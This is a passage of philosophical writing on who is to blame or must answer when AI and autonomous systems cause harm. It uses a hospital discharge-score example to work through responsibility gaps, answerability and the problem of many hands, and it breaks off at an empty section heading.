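Some writers worry that companies could use machines to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets up a machine for this purpose has made the kind of earlier choice that deserves blame.

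They also reject arguments that start from how much we would blame a human for the same act, as Sparrow does with the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They think a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and that nobody is troubled when a young child's act leaves no one to blame. That last claim is too strong, because if a toddler fires a gun, we blame the adult who left it within reach. But this example supports their view that the blame is indirect.

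### The driver with epilepsy

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure a few minutes into a journey and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not steer at that moment and did not know a seizure was coming. But she knew that she might have one and that it could cause an accident, and she chose to drive anyway. They conclude that she is responsible, and that people can therefore be responsible for events they could not control at the time.

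Their other example is an officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Sparrow had used child soldiers to show how a gap can arise. Lauwaert and Oimann think most people would hold the officer responsible. So do Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, who compare arming children to giving a learner the car keys and letting her drive off alone.

Lauwaert and Oimann say the most obvious culprit is the user, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks focus mainly on designers, manufacturers and regulators. In the discharge case, the hospital resembles the officer more than the clinician does, because the hospital chose the score that appeared on the clinician's screen.

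Lauwaert and Oimann use "responsible" to mean only that someone is a proper candidate for punishment or reward. They would need a further argument to show that the driver deserves blame. Suppose she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had told her it was safe to drive. She would still have known that a seizure was possible, but few people would blame her. If the original driver deserves blame, it is because she exposed other people to too much risk. The argument therefore needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

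### Control gaps and the duty to close them

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose such a standard. For them, an agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most machines cannot do this, but they can emulate it, as a self-driving car does when it brakes for a pedestrian. An agent has a "control gap" if and only if its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Such an agent exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her does not, however terrible the result.

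The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people. We forgive people some flaws that are part of being human, but we need not forgive a similar flaw in software if its makers could have avoided it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny holding that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people, which is how critics read them.

They think there is a "duty of moral control" to prevent or close control gaps. Adults have this duty regarding themselves, which is why they should not drive drunk. For machines, it falls on designers, manufacturers and regulators, among others. The duty is second-order, meaning it is a duty to make sure one can fulfil one's other duties. For example, a hospital should not send home patients who are unsafe to leave, so it should also make sure its way of identifying them is good enough.

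Practitioners who leave a control gap open are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly to blame for any harm it causes. So a hospital that installs an untested score has done something wrong even if, by luck, no patient dies that year.

Practitioners can close a control gap by increasing the machine's control or by reducing the control it needs. They could increase its control by giving people meaningful control over the machine or, in theory, by building a machine that is a moral agent. They could reduce the control it needs by adding safety barriers, such as software that shows no colour when laboratory results are missing, or a nurse who telephones each patient the day after discharge. They could also restrict where the machine operates, as regulators do by keeping drones away from built-up areas. A hospital could do this by using the score only for patients under 85.

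### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners supported the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based such a theory on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was the person's own. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how he decides, so he cannot blame the coin for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous systems in a similar way, as part of how people decide and act. They set two conditions:

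- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs shows how tracking can fail. It did well because most wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A discharge score could fail in a similar way. If doctors had ordered few tests for the healthiest patients in its training data, it might treat a lack of tests as a sign of health, and rate a frail woman green because nobody had examined her properly.

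Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will take care of that. Similarly, the engineers may know that the score ignores patients' home circumstances but assume clinicians will ask about them. The clinician may accept responsibility for the discharge but assume the score already includes the patient's home circumstances. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

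It isn't enough to have a person somewhere in the process, such as someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who rely on automatic systems to avoid collisions. A pilot should check beforehand that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, but he can't inspect everything himself, so its designers must make such checks possible. The discharge company would likewise have to give hospitals the error rates for different groups of patients.

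Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that tracking is hard to achieve when the relevant reasons do not favour a single answer. This is common in discretionary decisions. If there are reasons for keeping the woman in hospital and reasons for sending her home, and neither set clearly outweighs the other, a score that responds perfectly to reasons still needs something else to produce a colour. In practice, this is the cut-off.

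Kozlovski also discusses a case from Baum and colleagues, in which a manager rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an opaque but accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but the manager justifiably believes it is not. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not accountable for the discrimination, because he lacked the necessary knowledge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then ask whether those who built or accredited the program were careless.

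### How often a system may fail

Simpson and Müller give a more detailed account of acceptable risk, based on engineering. A system's "tolerance level" is their term for how reliable it ought to be. A bridge, for example, might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses after rainfall expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

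As with deaths among green patients, we often cannot tell from a single failure whether a product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller use the example of the malaria drug Mefloquine, and suppose that it should cause hallucinations in at most one in 1,000 people who take it. If a product is as reliable as it ought to be, nobody is to blame for the harm it still causes, although the drug company may owe compensation to those who hallucinate. Simpson and Müller call this a gap in blameworthiness, whereas Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call it a blameless accident.

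Simpson and Müller require that autonomous weapons pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technologically feasible. They also consider how the risk is distributed, using an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and about 20 die. Another reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, and about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but Simpson and Müller find it objectionable unless there is some special reason for it, because it endangers some people to protect others. They do not object in the same way to a policy that lowers everyone's risk by unequal amounts.

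### Ten thousand discharges

Suppose that in 10,000 discharge decisions, clinicians working alone would wrongly send home 300 patients, while the hospital would wrongly send home 200 if it followed the score. Of those 200, 40 are over 85 and live alone, a group on which the company never tested the score. The 10,000 decisions include 500 patients from this group, and clinicians working alone would have wrongly sent home 25 of them.

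| Patients | Number | Misjudged by clinicians alone | Misjudged by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 85 and living alone | 500 | 25 (5%) | 40 (8%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 275 (2.9%) | 160 (1.7%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 200 (2%) |

Using the score leads to 100 fewer mistakes overall, but it raises the risk for the untested group, as Lenman's second policy does for its unlucky million. The hospital could have helped the others without raising that risk. If it had used the score for the 9,500 and left the 500 to clinicians, there would have been 185 mistakes instead of 200.

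If the company sold the score for all patients, it is directly to blame for not testing it on a group that any hospital would have. This blame concerns all 500 patients, including the 460 the score judged correctly, because the company exposed them all to a risk it had not measured. The company is also indirectly to blame for some of the harm. If it had tested the score on this group and warned the hospital, clinicians would have decided these cases and made 25 mistakes. If all 25 were among the 40 patients the score misjudged, the other 15 would have stayed in hospital. If none were, all 40 would have stayed. The failure to test therefore harmed between 15 and 40 patients, but a particular family may never find out whether their relative was one of them.

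The hospital shares the blame if it knew, or could easily have discovered, that nobody had tested the score on this group. If the company falsely claimed to have tested the score on everyone, the hospital may have an excuse. The clinician also has an excuse, unless something about the patient should have made him doubt the score.

The other 160 mistakes involve patients for whom the score's error rate is well below the clinicians' rate, though it may still be higher than it should be. Suppose 30 of these mistakes happened because laboratory results arrived late and the hospital ignored complaints about the delay. The hospital is directly to blame for ignoring the complaints and indirectly to blame for the 30 mistakes. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the remaining 130, on this view nobody is to blame for them.

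This may be hard for some of the 130 families to accept. Using the score prevents some of the clinicians' mistakes but causes new ones, so a clinician working alone might have kept some of these patients in hospital. The hospital can reply that, as far as anyone could tell beforehand, the score made each patient safer. That justifies using the score, but the families may still want an explanation or compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in explanation from gaps in blame, and they criticise writers who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem. This case gives their criticism some support.

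### Foreseeing a kind of failure

The main objection to this view comes from Matthias's premise about control. Someone who accepts that premise could say that nobody gained enough control over what happened to this woman just by knowing that the score would sometimes be wrong.

Lauwaert and Oimann reply that general knowledge can be enough. The owner of a self-driving car does not know when or where it will have an accident, but she knows, or should know, that it might hit a cyclist. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* summarises Johannes Himmelreich's related point that a commander may be unable to control whether an autonomous weapon causes a certain harm, but can still control the risk of it. We already blame drunk drivers on this basis, even though they do not know whom they will hit.

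The reply needs a limit, because any failure is foreseeable if we describe it vaguely enough. If knowing that both the score and doctors will make mistakes were enough for blame, practitioners would be to blame for all 200 mistakes, however careful they had been. The description has to be specific enough to suggest a reasonable precaution. For example, if the score may fail for very old people who live alone, there is a reason to test it on them. The same requirement applies to the language model in the last section, whose notes led it to assume that families usually cope. Nobody could have predicted that particular note, but the hospital could have predicted that some notes would be misleading and asked someone to read them.

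Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who believe in such gaps. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to identify or reduce the dangers, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, so Königs infers that gaps can arise only when people have been neither careless nor malicious. He then asks for examples of behaviour that would be blameless if it led an autonomous system to cause harm, but blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to do so. Until someone gives them, he thinks we have little reason to believe in gaps, although he does not rule them out.

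A defender could answer that careful testing will reveal most of the dangers of a lift with fixed rules, so when such a lift injures someone, there is often a careless person to blame. If careful testing reveals fewer of the dangers of an AI agent, more of the harm it causes will be nobody's fault. This is plausible, but it also gives practitioners a reason not to deploy the agent. A hospital that cannot estimate how often an agent will send home the wrong patients does not know whether the risk is acceptable, and it is hard to see how the hospital could let the agent decide and still be careful.

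There may still be cases where practitioners had good evidence that the risk was low and the system then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that such cases may leave a responsibility gap, because the people involved lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. They claim only that a lack of control does not by itself create a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call these cases accidents.

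### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon think this debate has made little progress because it repeats an older one about what responsibility is. On one view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and people should hold her responsible only if those facts make her so. The other view developed from P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*. On this view, people's practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment, determine who is responsible.

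One objection to the second view is that it seems to make responsibility a matter of popular opinion, though toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Its defenders usually answer that the reactions must also be fitting. For the 130 unavoidable mistakes, they would ask whether a family who knows all the facts could fittingly resent the hospital. Someone who holds the first view would ask only what the practitioners knew and controlled.

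Oimann and Tollon classify several writers by the view they seem to assume. Sparrow and Himmelreich both take the first view, but Sparrow accepts that there are gaps and Himmelreich denies it. Mark Coeckelbergh and Daniel Tigard take the second view, and Tigard argues that our practices are flexible enough to deal with AI. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who takes the second view and believes in gaps.

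This helps to explain why Sparrow and Tigard seem to talk past each other. It does not explain why Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree, since both think that responsibility depends on control, or why Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject Matthias's conclusion, since they too require control and knowledge. These writers disagree about what a person has to control. If someone must be able to control the particular outcome when it happens, then nobody at the company or the hospital's head office is responsible for the woman's death, but the drunk driver is not responsible for his crash either. If it is enough that someone could have kept the risk to an acceptable level, then responsibility for the death depends on what practitioners did before the woman came into hospital.

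## The view that practitioners must answer even without fault

Even when a hospital and its supplier have kept the risk as low as they reasonably could, some patients who should have stayed will be sent home, like the 130 in the earlier calculation. Kiener agrees with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks that nobody deserves blame for such harms, but he argues that practitioners still have to answer for them.

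He calls this strict moral answerability. Answering means giving one's reasons, so an eyewitness who only reports how an accident happened is not answering for it. According to Kiener, a person must answer for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. She caused it or contributed to it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

"Strict" means that she need not have been at fault.

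### The lorry driver

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A sober, alert and well-trained lorry driver runs over a child who has dashed into the road. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the sorrow of someone who wishes his own actions had not contributed to a tragedy. Kiener uses it to work out what the driver owes. The driver caused the child's death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he meets both conditions. The child's parents may demand that he tell them what precautions he took and acknowledge his part. He can simply say that he did his best and could not have prevented it. He owes them this answer even if they already know he drove carefully, because they may need to hear it from him.

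David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. He thinks people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the child's death doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting a child, and he has no grounds for driving differently in future.

To defend his view, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to do what she has reason to do, "the reason does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A mother who has a reason to take her children to the beach today, but has to work, now has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, and Kiener argues that the next best thing is to answer the parents, because dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be callous and would hurt them again. Answering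 also gives the parents, who have suffered most of the harm, a right against him.

Gardner's view does not apply straightforwardly to the driver, because Kiener assumes that the driver took every reasonable care and so fully met his obligation. Kiener replies that the outcome still differed from what the precautions were meant to achieve. It might be simpler to say that the driver also had a reason not to kill the child, and failed to act in line with it however carefully he drove.

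Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, though he does not regard the argument as conclusive. One could object that ordinary decency explains it just as well, since a witness who had comforted the dying child would also be callous to refuse to speak to the parents. But the parents could demand that the driver justify his own conduct, which they could not demand of the witness.

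Strict answerability resembles strict liability, a legal rule under which a court can convict someone or make him pay compensation whatever he intended or knew, even if he took care. Someone who is strictly answerable, however, can avoid blame by showing that he took care. A hospital that was strictly liable for its discharges would have to pay the woman's family even if it had tested the score thoroughly. If it is strictly answerable, it has to tell them how it tested the score and acknowledge its part in her death, but it does not have to pay them for that reason alone.

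### Carol and Dan

Failures of AI systems usually have many causes. Kiener considers three ways causes can combine. In the example, Carol designs software for self-driving cars, Dan uses one of the cars, and neither is at fault.

- Each cause is enough by itself. An unforeseen anomaly in Carol's software makes the car accelerate, and so do Dan's settings. Either would have caused the crash, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment. Both Carol and Dan must answer.
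- One cause is only a backup. Dan's settings make the car speed up. If they had not, a malfunction in Carol's backup safety system would have done so. Only Dan must answer for the crash, because Carol's system did not bring it about.
- Both causes are necessary. Carol's software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan has bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. The car skids and crashes, which it would not have done with different software or different tyres. Both must answer.

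When each cause is enough on its own to produce the outcome, Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman, who denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it, so the presence of another culprit is not an excuse.

Cases in which several causes are necessary seem to be the most common with AI, and they are harder to assess. Sara Bernstein argues that a person's responsibility is proportionate to her causal contribution, but its size depends on what causing something means. If it means transferring energy, Carol and Dan each contribute less when both causes are necessary, because neither supplies enough for a crash. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the crash would not have happened if either had been absent. Kiener does not need to settle this, because a person either has to answer or does not. A larger contribution may strengthen her obligation or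 make her the right person to ask first, but even a tiny contribution is enough to create it.

The verdict on backups oddly implies that whether the company must answer for the death depends on whether the clinician relied on the discharge score. Suppose he decides from his own examination that the woman can go home, and only then looks at the screen, which shows green. If he had been unsure, the colour would have persuaded him. The company is in the same position as Carol with her backup system, and need not answer for the death. It must answer if he looked at the screen first and relied on it. The daughter has no way of knowing which happened, and the clinician may not be sure himself. She could still ask the company why it rated her mother green, since Kiener allows that someone who did not cause a harm may be responsible for other things.

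### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks practitioners easily meet the second condition too. Everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks, and most have more specific ones. For a self-driving car, engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try out unusual situations, interface designers must make warnings clear, and executives must not let commercial goals override safety. If the car kills someone, all of them may have to answer for it, along with regulators, consultants and the user. Kiener concludes that the problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility.

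He concludes that this creates a dilemma, because nobody has the means to hold so many people answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He writes that with abundance "we cannot use what we have", whereas in a responsibility gap we lack the responsibility we want.

The second half of the dilemma seems too strong. Questioning one person before another is unfair only if there is no good reason to start with that person, and Kiener has already given one, which is the size of that person's contribution.

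Nickel's account gives another reason. Kiener largely assumes that practitioners are obliged to guard against harm, whereas Nickel can say that the company and the hospital took on that obligation by inviting the clinician's trust. A contractor who wrote the code for importing blood tests probably didn't invite anyone's trust. He may still have to answer because of his general obligation, but it makes sense for the clinician to go to the company and the hospital first.

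Inviting trust creates an obligation only to the clinician, whom a wrong rating misleads. The daughter's demand rests on the ordinary duty not to harm patients. Together, these obligations cover the 130 unavoidable mistakes. If a patient went home partly because of the score, the company and the hospital must tell her family what the score was for, how they tested it, how often they expected it to be wrong and why they accepted that rate. An honest answer might be that the score makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, that nobody knew how to prevent this one, and that the hospital is sorry. The engineers must still answer even if they cannot explain why she got a green rating, because Kiener does not require a detailed account of how the harm came about.

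### Entanglement with one's own work

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it, as parents do when their young children cause harm. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only expressed disapproval, as a diner at the next table might, we would think they did not understand something about being a parent.

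Goetze calls the parents' connection to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Williams's driver is entangled with his own earlier self, who might have acted differently although he had no reason to. Engineers are entangled with a machine-learning system because they choose its training data, shape the goals it learns to pursue and decide when it has learned enough. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. After a failure, they should apologise, help the victims make sense of what happened and change the system, or perhaps refuse to do such work again. They may also take some credit when a system does good, and Goetze points out that strict liability has no equivalent of this.

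Goetze explains better than Kiener why engineers should repair the score as well as answer questions about it. The account is less convincing about how much each person owes. Goetze thinks entanglement creates an obligation when the connection is central to someone's identity, and otherwise only a reason that other reasons can outweigh. An engineer who regards the score as her life's work would then owe the family more than a colleague who did the same work for the salary. If Goetze replied that what matters is the importance of the role rather than the engineer's feelings about it, the obligation would come from the role, much as it does for Kiener.

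*From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) applies the idea to machine-learning scientists whose results others cannot reproduce, and argues that they are strongly entangled with their past selves. The argument would cover a researcher at the company who reported the score's accuracy in good faith and later found that no hospital could match it.

### Taking responsibility by declaration

If practitioners ought to take responsibility, perhaps they can make themselves responsible just by saying so. Champagne and Tonkens think a military commander can and must do this in advance, by accepting blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command may cause. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, rejects their view. The objection, as Da Silva (2024) reports it in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, is that the commander's declaration cannot make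 blame appropriate if she was not at fault, and adds nothing if she was, because she would deserve blame anyway.

Kiener thinks people can nevertheless make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, by a speech act that works like giving consent. A hospital director who told the daughter "I will answer for this" would give her a right to an answer. David Enoch similarly thinks the lorry driver is not responsible straight after the accident but ought to make himself responsible.

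Critics object that words cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply with his later idea of strict answerability, on which the director was already answerable, along with many other people. By stepping forward, she permits the family to question her in particular, so they do not wrong her by leaving the others alone. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws a helpful comparison with the way states waive their immunity in international law. A state's waiver allows a court to hear a claim that already exists against it.

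However, this solves the dilemma only if someone volunteers. A hospital could decide in advance who will answer to families, but it might choose badly. Da Silva imagines a case in which several teams build a medical AI tool, and the licensing scheme requires them to name someone who will be responsible for its errors. A lottery gives one team the choice, and the team's members vote for their least popular colleague, who mostly assisted the others.

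### Facing the people harmed

Suppose the hospital sends a press officer, who reads the family an accurate and sympathetic statement. The family has an explanation, but nobody who worked on the score has had to face them. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think this separation is the distinctive problem with AI. They call the usual focus on knowledge and control a "red herring", because people often lack both. Psychological experiments suggest that hunger, stereotypes and other influences affect people's choices without their noticing, and that people often make up reasons afterwards, though Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well these findings replicate. We still hold one another responsible despite these limits. Following Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they justify this practice on the grounds that it trains people to become more responsible.

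The training works only if people are vulnerable to one another. A doctor who has to tell a daughter why her mother died may find the conversation painful and be more careful as a result. Software cannot feel that pain, and large organisations keep most of the people behind the software away from those it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap. They object that Kiener's proposal about taking responsibility does not fully explain why it matters who takes it.

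Vallor and Vierkant go too far in setting knowledge and control aside, since we need both to tell the 130 unavoidable mistakes from those that a simple test would have prevented. But they do give a reason for asking one person rather than another to answer. The analyst who set the cut-off and the manager who bought the score could learn something from meeting the daughter that would affect their later decisions, while the press officer could not.

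Vallor and Vierkant partly agree with Daniel Tigard, who is a pluralist about responsibility. Tigard thinks people hold many kinds of beings responsible in different ways, and already know how to deal with those that cannot answer for themselves, such as dogs that bite. He thinks people can also demand that an AI system do better in future. As *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his view, there is no gap to bridge once we have clarified the concepts. Vallor and Vierkant reply that Tigard does not explain what justifies these practices, and that he may be too optimistic about extending them to systems that are not vulnerable to anyone.

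Goetze gives a further reason for doubt by comparing retraining a harmful system to retraining a dangerous dog, which doesn't hold the dog responsible. If the company retrains the scoring system after the woman's death, future patients may be safer, but still nobody answers to her daughter for it.

### Whether an answer is enough

Some families will feel that an explanation is too light a consequence for the hospital. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a self-driving vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and think a corporate fine would not satisfy the victims unless somebody was also morally blamed. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable way of holding one another answerable, it is unclear why they would need blame as well. He thinks blame is appropriate only where the answers reveal fault.

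Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys what philosophers think blame is for. It may deter wrongdoing, make people more sensitive to moral reasons, inspire remorse, or protest against the attitude behind an act. These purposes hardly apply to the 130 unavoidable mistakes, because nobody did anything wrong, so Kiener is right that blame would add little. But in the case of the homeless camp, somebody was probably careless about what the vehicle would do to save time, and an explanation alone would not give the victims everything they were owed.

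The view may also spread duties too widely. A lorry driver who kills a child will probably have to answer to one family in his lifetime, but an engineer whose score is used in fifty hospitals might have to answer to thousands, and so might everyone on her team. Kiener can say that people who contributed little have weaker obligations, but thousands of weak obligations are still a heavy burden, and careful people might give up useful work to avoid it. It seems more reasonable for the company and the hospital to answer most requests, with individuals obliged to help them do so truthfully. But fewer practitioners would then meet the people they had harmed, which is what worries Vallor and Vierkant.

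Others will say that owing someone an answer is not moral responsibility. Kiener responds that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap, because nobody needs to be. If strict answerability is a form of responsibility, responsibility is not absent when AI causes harm. If strict answerability is not responsibility, a good practice of answering may still remove the need for anything more. Matthias counted people as responsible if others could rightly expect them to explain themselves, so strict answerability would fill the gap as he defined it. It would not fill Danaher's retribution gap, because some people would still want to punish someone.

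### When someone should fill a gap

Da Silva assumes that there are cases in which the best theories of responsibility assign people less of it than seems right, and considers when someone should make up the difference. He does not mean that this person becomes fully responsible. She does what a responsible person would have done and nobody else is doing, such as apologising or paying compensation. He proposes six conditions for calling on someone to do this:

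1. The harm is more than trivial. It would not be worth finding someone to answer for software that occasionally overcharges people a dollar for a film.
2. The gap was unavoidable, or there were good reasons to let it arise.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would serve one of the purposes of holding people responsible.
5. There is a particular person or organisation whom others can fairly ask to do it.
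6. There is no other acceptable way to achieve the same purpose.

The unavoidable mistakes on the ward can meet the first four conditions. Sending a patient home too early can kill her, the hospital had a good reason to use a score that made fewer mistakes than its doctors, and somebody can still apologise to her family or compensate them.

The fifth condition protects people like the unpopular team member. Da Silva also thinks it would be unjust to make one developer bear the whole burden of a tool that benefits many people. This counts against a rule like Champagne and Tonkens's, under which one person accepts all the responsibility in advance. Whoever answers must also be able to do what the family needs. A chief executive who joined the hospital last month can apologise on its behalf, but may be unable to say why the hospital bought the score.

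The sixth condition has different implications for compensating the families and for answering them. An insurance fund could compensate them without anyone taking responsibility, and Da Silva prefers such schemes where they are enough. But compensation would not explain to the daughter why the hospital relied on a colour, so someone at the hospital should. Da Silva would regard this as a second-best solution, because it requires more of people than the best theories of responsibility do. On Kiener's view, the hospital's staff already owed the daughter that explanation.

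## How accountability divides among designers, companies, deployers and users

Somebody owes the daughter an explanation, but it is not obvious who, because each party did less than the others combined. Engineers at the company chose the data behind the green label, managers released the score, a hospital committee bought it, and the clinician acted on it.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), writing about government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, and Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In a large hospital, for example, the director may never have heard of a score that one ward uses,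 and blaming everyone equally would treat a porter the same as a manager who skipped a safety check.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, prefers to judge each person's responsibility individually. He asks whether a person's act or omission was a cause of the harm, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks we can blame more people than we usually do if we stop accepting certain excuses.

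One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in organisations. Suppose either of two managers could have approved the score for release, and both wanted to. If the one who signed is excused because her colleague would have signed anyway, he would have had the same excuse if he had signed instead, and nobody could be responsible for the release. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no alternative cause present, the harm would not have happened without it.

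Another excuse is ignorance. A manager may not have known that her team skipped a test, but Thompson thinks she is still responsible if she should have known such lapses were likely, for example because she paid bonuses for finishing early. Officials also say they had no choice, when they usually mean they disliked their options. An engineer whose boss wants the score by Friday can still write in the manual that nobody has tested it on people over 85.

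Accountability is also easier to assign for a specific failure than for the final harm. Thompson discusses the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where it may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage as a whole, but easier to name people who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it is easier to establish who left the oldest patients out of the tests than who caused this woman's death.

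In a pure case of many hands, the people involved deserve enough blame between them to account for the harm, but it is hard to work out who deserves it. A responsibility gap exists when they deserve too little blame to account for the harm, even if investigators know what each person did. The two problems can overlap. Thompson concedes that the harm done by a large organisation can exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve. Under the mismatch definition, that excess is a responsibility gap.

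### Whether AI gaps are a separate problem

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI reduce to older problems. Which problem applies depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. According to Llorca Albareda's 2024 abstract of the argument, we should understand the system as we understand responsible organisations if it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, but we are left with the problem of many hands if it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility or is not a moral agent at all.

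This seems right about the discharge score. Most of the difficulty in assigning blame for the woman's death comes from the number of people involved, and it would be much the same if they had produced a paper checklist. But Matthias's original worry about machines that learn can arise with only one person. A farmer might write a program to steer his tractor, train it on his own land and supervise it alone. The program then learns something he could not have foreseen, and the tractor injures a walker. If he seems hard to blame, the number of people involved cannot be the reason. Someone who denies that there is a responsibility gap has to argue that he was careless or that the injury was an accident, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would.

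The comparison with organisations is imperfect too, because what a group does depends entirely on what its members do, whereas the designers of an AI system only influence what it does, as List notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Llorca Albareda accepts that AI differs from other technologies in some ways. Its makers have new things to answer for, such as huge databases and the criteria they use in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread.

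### When a company itself is to blame

Philip Pettit thinks a company can deserve blame in its own right. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, he says a responsible agent must face significant choices, recognise the relative value of its options and be able to choose accordingly, conditions much like those List applied to AI systems. Organised groups such as businesses and universities routinely meet them. The company behind the discharge score can release it or wait, its staff can raise patients' safety as a reason to wait, and its board can act on that reason.

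Pettit argues for blaming the company as well as the people in it, because they may have excuses the company lacks. Suppose two teams at the company evaluate the score. One leaves out people who live alone, because the other team is studying them. The other leaves out people over 85, because the first team has already covered that age group. Both reasons are sensible, but neither team has tested the score on people over 85 who live alone. The company has both reports and no procedure for comparing them, so it can be at fault even if neither team is.

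Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, adopt a weaker view, on which a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members. They would look for a person who should have compared the reports or given somebody the job, and often there is one. But the founders may have divided up the work sensibly when the company had five employees, and the company may have gradually outgrown that arrangement after they left. In that case, it seems more accurate to blame the company than to search for an individual.

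Thompson doubts that it matters much whether a company is a moral agent, because a court can fine it and the public can condemn it either way. It may still matter to the daughter, because the company's apology is an admission of fault only if the company is an agent that wronged her mother. Otherwise, its spokesman is just expressing regret about what some colleagues did.

Individual engineers can still be responsible. List argues that a company's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members, but he also thinks members are responsible if they knowingly carried out the company's action, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. A project leader who knowingly shipped an untested score carried out the release, the board may have authorised it, and whoever split the testing between two teams designed the faulty arrangement. An engineer who drew the green icon did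 none of these things, although her work reached the clinician's screen. Thompson adds that individuals have to carry out any reforms and suffer the effects of any penalty, so we cannot avoid the question of their responsibility by blaming only the company.

### The moral crumple zone

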